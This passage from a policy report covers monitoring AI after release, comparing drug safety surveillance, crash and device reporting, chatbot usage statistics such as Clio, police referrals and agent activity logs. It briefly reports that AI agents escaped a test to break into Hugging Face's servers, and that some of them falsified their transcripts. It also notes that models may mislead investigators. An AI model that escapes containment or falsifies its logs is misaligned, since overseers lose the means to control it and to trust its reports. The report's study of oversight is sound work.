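The two analyses complemented each other. The trials assigned the drug at random, so patients already at risk of suicide should have been spread evenly between the groups, but suicidal behaviour was rare in any one trial. The claims covered far more people, but doctors had chosen each patient's drug. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* warns that such choices, together with poor information about patients, can bias estimates of a drug's effects.

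Linked data about AI would mostly cover people who chose which chatbot to use and how much to use it, which makes it hard to show that a chatbot caused harm. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, for example, and if they later become depressed, the loneliness may be the cause. AI developers could often run something closer to a randomized trial, because they can give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. OpenAI did this before launching its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it measured whether users liked the answers rather than whether the model harmed them.

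### What linking requires

The insurance claims came from Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring medical products. As of April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people whose insurers were still adding data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The insurers and other partners put their records into the same format. When the FDA has a question, each partner runs the same analysis on its own data and returns only totals, as *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* explains. AI companies could use a similar arrangement to answer a regulator's question without handing over conversations.

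To investigate whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, a regulator would need several things from the records:

- **The model version.** Reports that mentioned only "ChatGPT" would mix the sycophantic GPT-4o update with the versions before and after it.
- **The application.** A therapy app and a coding tool can run on the same model with different instructions and safeguards, and a fault in the app may have nothing to do with the model.
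- **The time.** If somebody's distress began before their first conversation, the chatbot did not start it, though it may have made it worse.
- **A shared vocabulary.** If one company files a case under "self-harm" and another under "policy violation", a search for either term will miss half of them.
- **A comparison group.** The regulator needs to know how often similar people harm themselves when they use another chatbot or none.

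A shared vocabulary is hard to achieve. Stavropoulou and her co-authors describe researchers who tried to combine reports about heparin, a blood thinner, from three hospital reporting systems and found that each used different terms for the places where errors happened. The FDA did not launch a unified system for adverse events until March 2026. It called its earlier systems "outdated and fragmented", according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026).

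A missing label can make a lot of monitoring useless. German law requires drug companies to register the studies they run on medicines already on sale, partly so that the studies can detect rare side effects. Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues obtained the registration documents for 558 studies from 2008 to 2010 (*Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety*, 2017). The companies planned to enrol more than a million patients and pay doctors over €217 million. The researchers searched the regulator's public database but could not identify any adverse reaction reports from these studies.

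That does not prove that the companies concealed anything, because the database did not record which study a report came from and may have included reports from these studies. But some contracts required doctors to report reactions only to the company that paid for the study. Most of the studies were also too small to detect rare reactions. The median study planned to enrol 600 patients, but researchers need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. Only 21 studies planned to enrol more than 10,000.

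Several of the researchers belonged to Transparency International Germany, which had sued two authorities to obtain the documents, so they were not neutral about secrecy. Their finding still points to a risk in leaving AI monitoring to developers, because a company can spend heavily on monitoring without producing anything that an outsider can connect to a harm.

### What monitoring has achieved in medicine

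Medicines go through far stricter trials before sale than AI models do, and regulators still find problems afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance* reports that 71 of 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or a safety announcement. The median time from approval to these events was 4.2 years.

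Linked records have helped with some of these problems. An infant developed dangerously low blood sugar after treatment with nadolol, a heart drug known as a beta-blocker. The FDA could not tell from one case how common the problem was, so it used Sentinel to study how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. It combined the results with other evidence and approved new warnings for all beta-blockers.

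Sentinel has also helped the FDA remove precautions. Patients taking clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, had to have regular blood tests, and doctors had to document the results under a special programme. The FDA used linked records to study how often the drug harmed patients' white blood cells and whether doctors followed the rules, and ended the programme in 2025. An AI regulator could similarly use good data to drop a restriction that turned out to be unnecessary.

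However, the linked records often lacked information the FDA needed. From 2016 to 2021, the FDA considered 330 safety concerns and judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 197 of them, about 60%, according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). A common reason was that insurance claims contain too little clinical detail. For example, a claim can show that a patient went to hospital but omit a test result or the severity of the illness. The FDA used the system to evaluate the other 133 concerns, and Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report that 54 of those evaluations had ended in a decision.

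The system has been less useful when analysts searched it without a particular suspicion. They scanned the records of eight widely used drugs for unexpected illnesses and mostly rediscovered known effects, such as nausea with semaglutide, the active ingredient of Wegovy. The FDA looked further into two alerts and closed both. The trials may already have found the important side effects, but the result still suggests that a government should not expect a large AI database to reveal unknown harms unless someone first notices something odd.

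It is harder to establish whether more monitoring leads regulators to act sooner. In 2007 Congress expanded the FDA's powers to monitor medicines and demand studies after approval. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared 560 treatments from before and after the change and found no statistically significant difference in the time to the FDA's first safety action. Among treatments that prompted an action within five years, the median time did fall from 3.1 years to 1.8, but that comparison leaves out treatments whose problems emerged later. Other changes in medicine over two decades also make it hard to attribute the drop to the law.

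Hospital incident reporting has a weaker record. Hospitals and other health services in England reported 612,414 patient safety incidents in the six months to March 2012. By one estimate, filling in the forms took the work of 1,184 full-time staff. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies of such systems around the world and found some evidence that reports led hospitals to correct their procedures, but little evidence that patients became safer as a result.

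Part of the problem was that few researchers measured the outcome. Twelve of the studies described training that followed incident reports, but only one presented evidence that the training had directly reduced errors. In that study, a British children's hospital trained the nurses who gave intravenous drugs. The hospital also began having two people check medicines before dispensing them, and reported medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. Even this result is uncertain, because staff may have made fewer errors or just reported fewer of them.

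Reporting worked better where staff agreed on what counted as an incident, as with blood transfusions, and where the clinical team that made the reports was responsible for acting on them. Teams often lack that responsibility. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of reports led to written recommendations for preventing a repeat. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) lists under-reporting and a lack of feedback as persistent problems. Connecting reports to corrective measures may therefore be the harder part of what Stein and colleagues propose.

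### Accident investigation

Transport investigators can often find a cause without comparing rates. After a plane crash, they recover the flight recorders, examine the wreckage and reconstruct what happened. Investigators needed only two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, to identify a common cause, because the recorders showed the same software repeatedly pushing the nose down after a sensor gave false readings. They could not have learned what to repair from the number of crashes and flights alone.

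Stein and colleagues cite a 2011 paper about the US National Transportation Safety Board for their claim that such investigations have reduced deaths only in high-income countries. Vehicles, training and traffic control have also improved for other reasons, so it is difficult to say how much of the decline came from investigations. If poorer countries have not benefited, a likely reason is that they lack the money or authority to carry out the investigators' recommendations.

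Unlike aviation investigators, AI investigators can repeat the event they are investigating. If a developer has kept the model version, the settings and the prompt, an investigator can submit the same CV a thousand times and change only the applicant's name. If the model recommends rejection more often under one name, the name caused the difference. The investigator would still need the employer's records to find out whether recruiters followed its recommendations.

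### Crash reports from automated cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run one of the largest incident reporting schemes for an AI product. In June 2021, it issued a standing general order that required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact.

The first data, which NHTSA published a year later, included 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. These figures are very little evidence of whether Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla had many more cars with such systems than most of its competitors. Its cars could also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers might not hear of a crash until a customer complained. The companies did not have to report how many miles people had driven with the systems on.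 NHTSA therefore warned readers not to use the data to compare manufacturers. It was in a worse position than the regulator with models A and B, because it knew neither the exposure nor the share of crashes that each company reported.

The order was more useful for investigating particular companies. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. If Cruise had not been legally required to report the crash, the agency would have had much less basis for a penalty.

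In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to its Autopilot system, after a long NHTSA investigation that drew partly on crash reports. When the agency closed the investigation the next year, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Even a company with unusually good data may therefore miss most of the accidents involving its product.

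Researchers can calculate crash rates for robotaxi companies that publish their mileage and compare them with rates for human drivers. Minor crashes complicate the comparison, because people often don't report them to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report many of them. But miles are a reasonably clear measure of exposure, and human drivers are an obvious comparison group.

### AI medical devices

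The FDA has authorised around a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined these reports for about 950 AI devices. They found that a handful of products accounted for almost all the reports, and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

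The reporting system works better for a pump that breaks than for software that becomes less accurate. If a hospital buys a new scanner, an AI tool may start to miss more tumours without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. A doctor may discover a missed tumour a year later and have no reason to suspect the software. The reports also don't include how many scans each tool has analysed, so a regulator can't tell whether a device with no reports is safe or rarely used.

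Recalls are somewhat better evidence that monitoring leads to repairs. In another 2025 study, published in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Manufacturers and the FDA evidently find and correct faults after release, but a recall does not show how many patients the fault harmed.

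### Why general-purpose models are harder

Sentinel can link a drug to a hospital stay because the same insurer pays for both. No organisation has a similar record linking people's conversations with a chatbot to what happened to them next. A regulator could try to match ChatGPT accounts with medical records, but this would be extremely intrusive, and many people would object with good reason. Totals by region or industry avoid the intrusion, but they can't show whether the people who used AI were the ones who came to harm.

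Exposure is also harder to define. A tablet contains a known dose, whereas one "use" of a model might be a request for a recipe or an agent's work over a whole day. The people at risk may not be users. Nobody at Hugging Face had asked OpenAI's agents to do anything, and rejected job applicants may not know which company's model screened their CV. Comparison groups may become scarce too, for example if nearly every employer in an industry screens applicants with AI.

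AI systems change much faster than drugs. The FDA needed two and a half years to investigate the GLP-1 drugs, which stayed the same throughout. In that time an AI developer may replace a model several times. AI systems' larger number of users partly makes up for this. For its first searches that didn't start from a particular suspicion, the FDA chose only drugs with at least 25,000 new users, and a popular chatbot can reach that number within minutes of an update. A developer with good logs could therefore detect a sudden change in the model's behaviour quickly, although a slow effect on mental health would still take months to appear.

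Linked data is likely to work best where one organisation already holds records of both the AI's output and the result. Hiring is a promising place to start, because an employer can compare a screening tool's advice with its own decisions. A regulator could ask many employers to run the same analysis and return only totals, as Sentinel's partners do. The regulator would also need some employers to interview a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected. Most of them would otherwise never get an interview, so nobody would learn how many were good candidates.

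## How much AI use governments can observe

An employer can compare a screening tool's advice with its own hiring decisions and send a regulator only the totals. Chatbots are harder to study this way because the information a regulator wants is mixed with private conversations. Governments can still learn a good deal about chatbot use without reading those conversations, but AI companies choose most of what outsiders learn, and published studies mainly cover consumers who use a few large services.

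### The civil liberties objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes. They often give more detail than they would type into a search engine, and the chatbot's follow-up questions can draw out more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT's consumer users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share would amount to about 50 million messages a day.

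Even critics who trust today's officials may object to monitoring because a later government could use the logs for other purposes. One government might collect logs to look for cyberattacks, and the next might search them for illegal immigrants or political opponents. A legal limit on reuse, like the one that binds the EU's AI Office, helps, but legislators could change it.

Existing tools give some support to this worry. Anthropic's Clio summarises how people use Claude without showing anyone their conversations. But when looking for misuse, the company turns off some of Clio's privacy protections and can trace results to individual accounts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Anthropic lets only a few authorised staff see those results, and it has good reasons to look for criminals. But a government with the same tool could switch from statistics to surveillance by changing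 some settings. The uses of such tools also tend to grow. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Clio did not support analysis by geography, but by 2026 outside researchers were using it to study attributes that included geographic region.

People may also change what they say if they know someone is watching. A man with suicidal thoughts might hide them from a chatbot if he expected the police to arrive, or he might switch to an unmonitored model on his own computer. The monitoring would then harm someone it was supposed to protect, and the data would become less accurate. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in the company, though it is hard to know how many would change their behaviour.

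These are strong reasons not to let governments hold people's conversations. They are much weaker reasons to withhold totals, such as the number of conversations about tax. Companies already scan conversations for misuse, so withholding totals from governments would not make the conversations private. Results that identify people need much stricter limits, because a government can arrest a user, while a company can only close the user's account.

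### Alerts to police

In Canada, politicians and privacy advocates have been debating since February 2026 whether AI companies should have to tell the police about dangerous users. On February 10, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI had shut down the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over concerning behaviour but had not notified the police.

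OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it. They found a violation of the usage policy, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before contacting the police. OpenAI has since changed its criteria, and The Logic quotes the company as saying it would now refer the same account to the police. The company also discovered that the shooter had evaded the ban by opening a second account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

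Mother Jones magazine has published an account of what ChatGPT told the shooter. The magazine does not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press notes in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), so the contents of the conversations remain unconfirmed. Nobody can know whether a referral in 2025 would have prevented the killings, because that depends on what the police would have found and done.

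OpenAI's monitoring detected the account about eight months before the attack. The dispute is about what the company should have done next. Linked statistics would not have helped, because they are designed to hide individuals. A government that wants companies to report dangerous people therefore needs a separate system from the one it uses to learn how people use AI, and it should not present one as the other.

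The Logic reported that Canadian federal ministers told OpenAI to change its safety protocols or face legislation. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). A duty to report threats would help because a company may be the only organisation that knows about a threat and may prefer to avoid the trouble of reporting it.

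The main difficulty is that very few users are dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 700 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence, and a filter catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The filter will flag about 70,000 harmless people, so nearly 99% of those it flags will be innocent. Staff could clear most of these people, but only by reading private conversations, and they would sometimes make mistakes.

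Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They also mistook the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters for harmful content. These classifiers were designed to detect breaches of Anthropic's rules, not to identify people who might go on to kill, but a filter for violence would also have to distinguish a real plan from a novel or a game.

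Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state" (BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). One possible compromise is for independent experts to decide which cases reach the police. The legal clinic CIPPIC writes that talks between the minister and OpenAI reportedly focused on having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. OpenAI would then no longer decide alone, but more strangers would read the conversations. The law should probably require companies to report only when a threat is specific and serious, because a vague duty would encourage them to report anything that might later embarrass them.

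Governments could supervise such a scheme using the total numbers of accounts a company flagged, accounts its staff reviewed, accounts it referred to the police, and referrals the police found useful. OpenAI has promised to work on transparency about its reports to the police, according to Global News.

The province's privacy commissioner has so far struggled to get information from OpenAI, despite having legal powers. The commissioner's office asked the company in February for its policies and the shooter's interactions with its products. The office says the company did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and, in September, ordered OpenAI to produce the information. By October 30, about eight months after the first request, OpenAI had asked a court to review the order.

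### Surveys, company figures and donated conversations

Statistical offices can ask businesses and households whether they use AI, as the US Census Bureau does with businesses. Surveys are the least intrusive source and can reach people who run a model on their own machine. But respondents may not know which model a product uses, and may misremember or understate what they do with it. Surveys of businesses also miss private use. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of messages to ChatGPT's consumer service in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

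That study is a good example of what a company can publish without exposing anyone's messages. OpenAI counted all consumer messages and analysed a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations more closely. Software removed personal details from one message in each conversation. A language model then assigned the message to fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers saw only the categories. They checked the method on public conversations by comparing the model's choices with people's.

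Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of use involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming, whereas an earlier Anthropic study had found that programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. A government that had only Anthropic's figures would have badly overestimated how much people use chatbots to write code. Chatterji and colleagues also found much less use for companionship than an analysis of online posts that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, probably because people post about AI companions more readily than about routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

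The sample omitted business accounts, closed accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and people who had opted out of training. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but a regulator worried about children would learn little from the sample, and one worried about crime would miss everyone OpenAI had already banned.

OpenAI also linked conversations to jobs for about 130,000 users. It used a "data clean room", which lets two organisations analyse their combined data without seeing each other's records. OpenAI's partner held employment information from public sources, approved each analysis in advance and returned no result for a group of fewer than 100 people. If the sample contained 99 anaesthesiologists, the system could report them only within a larger group, such as medical professionals. A statistical office could use the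 same arrangement to study AI use by occupation or region, although users might reasonably want a say in whether anyone linked their records.

Figures from different companies are hard to combine. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all sorted conversations by work activity but used different models, levels of detail and groupings. A government could easily fix this by specifying a common set of categories. Google's more recent ATLAS study covers 15 million interactions with Gemini, including some through the programming interface that application providers use (TechFinitive's *Here's how we're using AI*).

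Companies also choose what to leave out of their reports on AI use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports do not mention erotic or pornographic use. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, says of company data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it" (quoted in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*). The Observatory combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets, with 5,000 users and 52 models, so its collection is much more varied than one company's logs but far too small to reveal rare harms.

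The Observatory relies on conversations that users agreed to share. The best-known collection of this kind, WildChat, contains transcripts from people who shared them in exchange for free access to a chatbot. The largest version covers April 2023 to July 2025 and includes each user's country and a scrambled form of their internet address, so researchers can study a single country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 37,845 relevant conversations, or fewer than 1,400 a month. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that WildChat's users probably know more about technology than most people, because its chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers.

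Researchers can also pay a broader group of people to donate their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from volunteers paid by a data company. Payment may attract people who wouldn't visit Hugging Face, though people with secrets will still tend not to donate. Donors can also consent only for themselves, so if a recruiter donates a conversation containing an applicant's CV, the applicant hasn't agreed to share it.

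Consent is even less clear when researchers collect conversations from public links. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations collected this way from five chatbots. Some people who create such links may expect only a friend to read the conversation. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 report that more than 143,000 chatbot conversations were publicly accessible on Archive.org. Public collections are also often 6 to 12 months out of date and leave out harmful answers, according to *sharetrawl*, a dataset that tries to correct both problems.

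| Source | Detail | Main bias | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys by statistical offices | Who uses AI, by industry and region | Faulty memory; respondents may not know which model they use | Low |
| Aggregate company figures | Exact message counts and broad topics | The company chooses the questions and whom to exclude | Fairly low, though software processes the conversations |
| Donated conversations | Full text | Volunteers are not typical users | High, but with the donor's consent |
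| Automated summaries of logs | Thousands of specific topics | Model errors; rare events disappear | Moderate; depends on the privacy settings |

### How Clio groups conversations

Automated summaries can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose Anthropic runs Clio on a million conversations. In 4,000 of them, users ask Claude to rank job applicants, and in 12, users discuss a scandal at one small company.

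1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as "What task is the user working on?" Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A method called k-means sorts the answers into groups. It chooses a centre for each group, assigns every answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats until the groups settle.
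4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the 12 conversations about the scandal formed their own group, it would disappear here.
5. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details. The 4,000 conversations might become "Screen and rank job applicants".
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
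7. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings so that an analyst can explore them.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. The researchers also checked Clio's output from 5,000 real conversations and found no groups that contained private information. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in computing, so cost would not stop a government from asking for regular summaries.

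Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights, is less reliable for measuring how common a harm is. Anthropic warns in *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will usually find something, even when nothing important went wrong. For example, it may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories for counting and Clio's groups for understanding what each category contains. A regulator that needs exposure figures should ask for fixed categories, and use the groups to discover new uses that might need an audit.

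Some information can still leak. If a report says that 70 of 100 conversations involved low frustration and 29 medium frustration, readers can work out that the missing one involved high frustration. Before Anthropic published data from a 2026 pilot, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* and found that private details can leak despite its layers of protection. They dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such leaks.

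Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. They are much easier to apply to counts. Under a standard called differential privacy, a company adds random noise to each count, which limits how much the result can reveal about whether a particular person was in the data. Including or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If each person adds at most one to the count, random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to meet this standard. With ε = 0.1, the published count would typically be wrong by about 10, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but would make a count of 12 nearly useless. Governments mostly need large totals, so they could have strong privacy with little loss of accuracy.

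### Outside studies of Claude

In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups (one at Stanford, one at Oxford, and the evaluation organisation METR) design studies of Claude's logs. Each received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and dangerous details, but the researchers could otherwise publish findings that embarrassed it.

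According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. These findings are useful to a government that wants to know how much people rely on AI, but the 94% accuracy figure covers only conversation topics, so judgements like these may be less accurate.

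*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's paper, says that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of the conversations for violating its usage policies. Anthropic explains that it withheld descriptions of how users had evaded its safeguards but mostly kept descriptions of what they had attempted. It was reasonable to leave this material out of a public dataset, but a safety regulator would particularly want to see it, so the regulator should get its own copy.

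The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Researchers had to test their questions on WildChat first, where they could check the answers against the full text. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading results on Claude's logs, which contain less casual and creative use. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew and paid for the computing. It excluded business customers, so none of the three groups would have noticed if a hospital had started using Claude for triage through a business account.

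### Commercial secrets

Model hosts could fill that gap by reporting use by industry, but rivals could then see where to look for customers. Hosts could avoid most of this problem by sending their figures confidentially to a statistical office, which would publish only combined totals. The office would have to avoid revealing one company's figures when a total covers only a few companies. For example, if only two hosts serve hospitals and the office reports that hospitals made 100 million requests, a host that handled 60 million of them can work out that its rival handled 40 million. The office could prevent this by merging hospitals with other health services or withholding the figure. It would have to withhold figures most often for industries that depend on one or two suppliers, and that dependence is the risk Stein and colleagues want governments to find. Officials could still act on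 the confidential figures.

Delayed publication would also help, because last year's customer figures are less useful to a rival's sales team than current ones. The companies already accept short delays. In August, Anthropic released data from April and May, and OpenAI's September 2025 study included conversations from that July. A regulator could receive figures immediately and publish them six months or a year later.

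If only government officials see the figures on AI use, outsiders can't check whether those officials ignored a problem to protect an important company. Governments could let independent researchers send their analyses to a data clean room, a secure system that runs them on the private data and returns only totals. Some figures need little secrecy. OpenAI, for example, has published its total number of messages without apparent damage to its business.

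### Open-weight models

When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company has logs of that use to summarise. A statistical office can still ask businesses whether they run their own models and for what. An office that can require answers, as the UK's can, also covers businesses that would ignore a voluntary request. Surveys are therefore more important for open-weight models than for services like ChatGPT.

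Criminals will not report their AI use in the survey. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. No AI company would receive the prompts in such an attack, so governments would probably first hear of it from victims or security firms.

Matias and Zhang (2026) give this example in the summary of *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a policy memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They argue that New York's RAISE Act focuses too narrowly on the developers of the largest models. Because developers can't observe incidents with open-weight models, they want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including those who deploy the models. They also want the state to judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and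 which tools it has, rather than by the computing power used to train it.

Their criteria make sense for agents, because a small model that can move money may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They are also harder to apply, because a developer knows how much computing power it used but may not know that a customer has connected its model to a bank account. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting common standards for what they contain, which would matter especially if thousands of small companies had to report.

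### Monitoring agents through their tools

Governments can observe some AI agent activity by studying the public tools that agents use, because an agent built on an open-weight model may use the same tools as one built on Claude. The UK AI Security Institute's study of 177,436 tools therefore covers a part of the market that no single model host can see. Its results on payments and other actions interested financial authorities.

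Stein found the tools by searching GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and a registry called Smithery. The search produced 73,338 possible servers. After a language model helped remove unrelated entries and those without clearly described tools, 19,388 remained. Stein then matched 3,854 of these, which held about a quarter of the tools, to monthly download figures from two public software libraries.

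The results can give governments some advance warning. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. An official watching GitHub would have seen the idea four to eight months before it reached the general public.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads. Matias and Zhang cite the study as evidence that agents increasingly act in unrestricted settings. This is a fair inference about what developers are trying out, but Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect experiments rather than routine use. The figures also omit tools built into chatbots. Software and other IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, so the downloads somewhat overstate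 programmers' share of use.

Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool servers by February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If AI makes tools so easy to write that companies stop sharing them, a monitor that relies on public data will miss more of them each year.

### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Stein and colleagues propose two further sources of information about agents. One is an identifying code that an agent would show to websites. If the agent caused damage, the website's owner could give the code to the responsible developer, which would look up what happened.

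Identifying codes might not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that broke into its servers had escaped from a test and might not have carried them. A criminal could also remove the code. A digital signature would stop one agent from impersonating another, but it would not force an agent to identify itself. Websites could refuse visitors without a valid code, but then ordinary people might have to prove that they were human, perhaps by giving up their anonymity. Codes are therefore most useful for tracing accidents to agents whose owners follow the rules.

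The other proposal is activity logs, which record what an agent did. A useful log might include each tool the agent used, when it used it, what the action changed and whether a person approved it. Stein and colleagues note that researchers have avoided privacy problems by giving agents test tasks, but suggest that new techniques could make it possible to monitor real tasks. The logs could reveal as much private information as any chatbot conversation, since an agent may read its user's email and bank statements. The deployer should therefore keep them and send regulators only totals unless there is an incident.

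The log should also come from the software that runs the tools rather than from the agent's account of its work. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in their transcripts.

Payments would be a sensible place to start with both proposals. Banks already know who owns each account and record each transaction, so asking them to note when an agent made a payment would reveal little more about the customer. A financial regulator could then compare the number of payments agents made with the number of those payments that customers disputed. These counts would include payments by agents that run on open-weight models, but would miss payments by agents that pretended to be people and cryptocurrency payments that did not pass through a regulated company.

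## How findings after release could change audits

If customers began to dispute many more of the payments their AI agents make, a financial regulator would know that something had gone wrong, but not what. An auditor with access to the model could look for the cause and test whether the next version still had the fault. Auditors could use monitoring in at least four ways. They could turn incidents into tests, use data on real use to decide what to test, repeat an audit when agreed warning signs appear, and check whether a developer's monitoring works. Parts of each idea exist in current rules or proposals, but no government appears to have combined all four.

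### Turning incidents into tests

In the Philadelphia case, a model that was visiting websites sent the police a tip about a murder it had no information about. An auditor could copy the web page with the tip form and test whether a new model fills it in. One copy would not be enough, because the developer could train the model to avoid police forms without changing the tendency that caused the mistake. The auditor would also need variations, such as a tax office's fraud page or a hospital's complaints form, and would have to keep some of them secret from the developer. The auditor would then test later versions of the model on the same set.

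Air traffic services already do something similar. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), their design teams log incidents, and these logs can lead to new software features. In most of these organisations, a change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains part of this idea. When signatories list a model's risks, they must consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. They then write scenarios for each risk. The break-in at Hugging Face should therefore influence how OpenAI's competitors assess their own models, if they know enough about it. But developers make these assessments themselves, and no law appears to require them to turn incidents into tests for an outside auditor. GovAI proposes sharing the lessons of an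 incident with the whole industry, which would give auditors much of the material they need.

### Choosing which uses to test

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect data on what people use AI for, so that regulators can decide which uses to deal with first. Auditors could use the same data to revise their tests. In *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, evaluators revise their scenarios and measures as monitoring reveals changes in use. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar cycle for medicine, in which developers watch for changes in the product's behaviour and hospitals watch for effects on clinical safety. It warns that this monitoring may be limited if different organisations hold the data separately.

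Usage data should help decide which tasks enter an audit, but the severity of the possible harm should determine how many tests each task gets. Dividing tests in proportion to use can leave too few for rare tasks. If an auditor divides 1,000 test prompts this way, a task that makes up 0.5% of requests gets five. If the model passes all five, the auditor still cannot rule out a failure rate of 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 1%.

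The EU's Code also requires signatories to consider monitoring data when they identify risks. None of these schemes gives an outside auditor a general right to see a developer's usage data.

### Deciding when to repeat an audit

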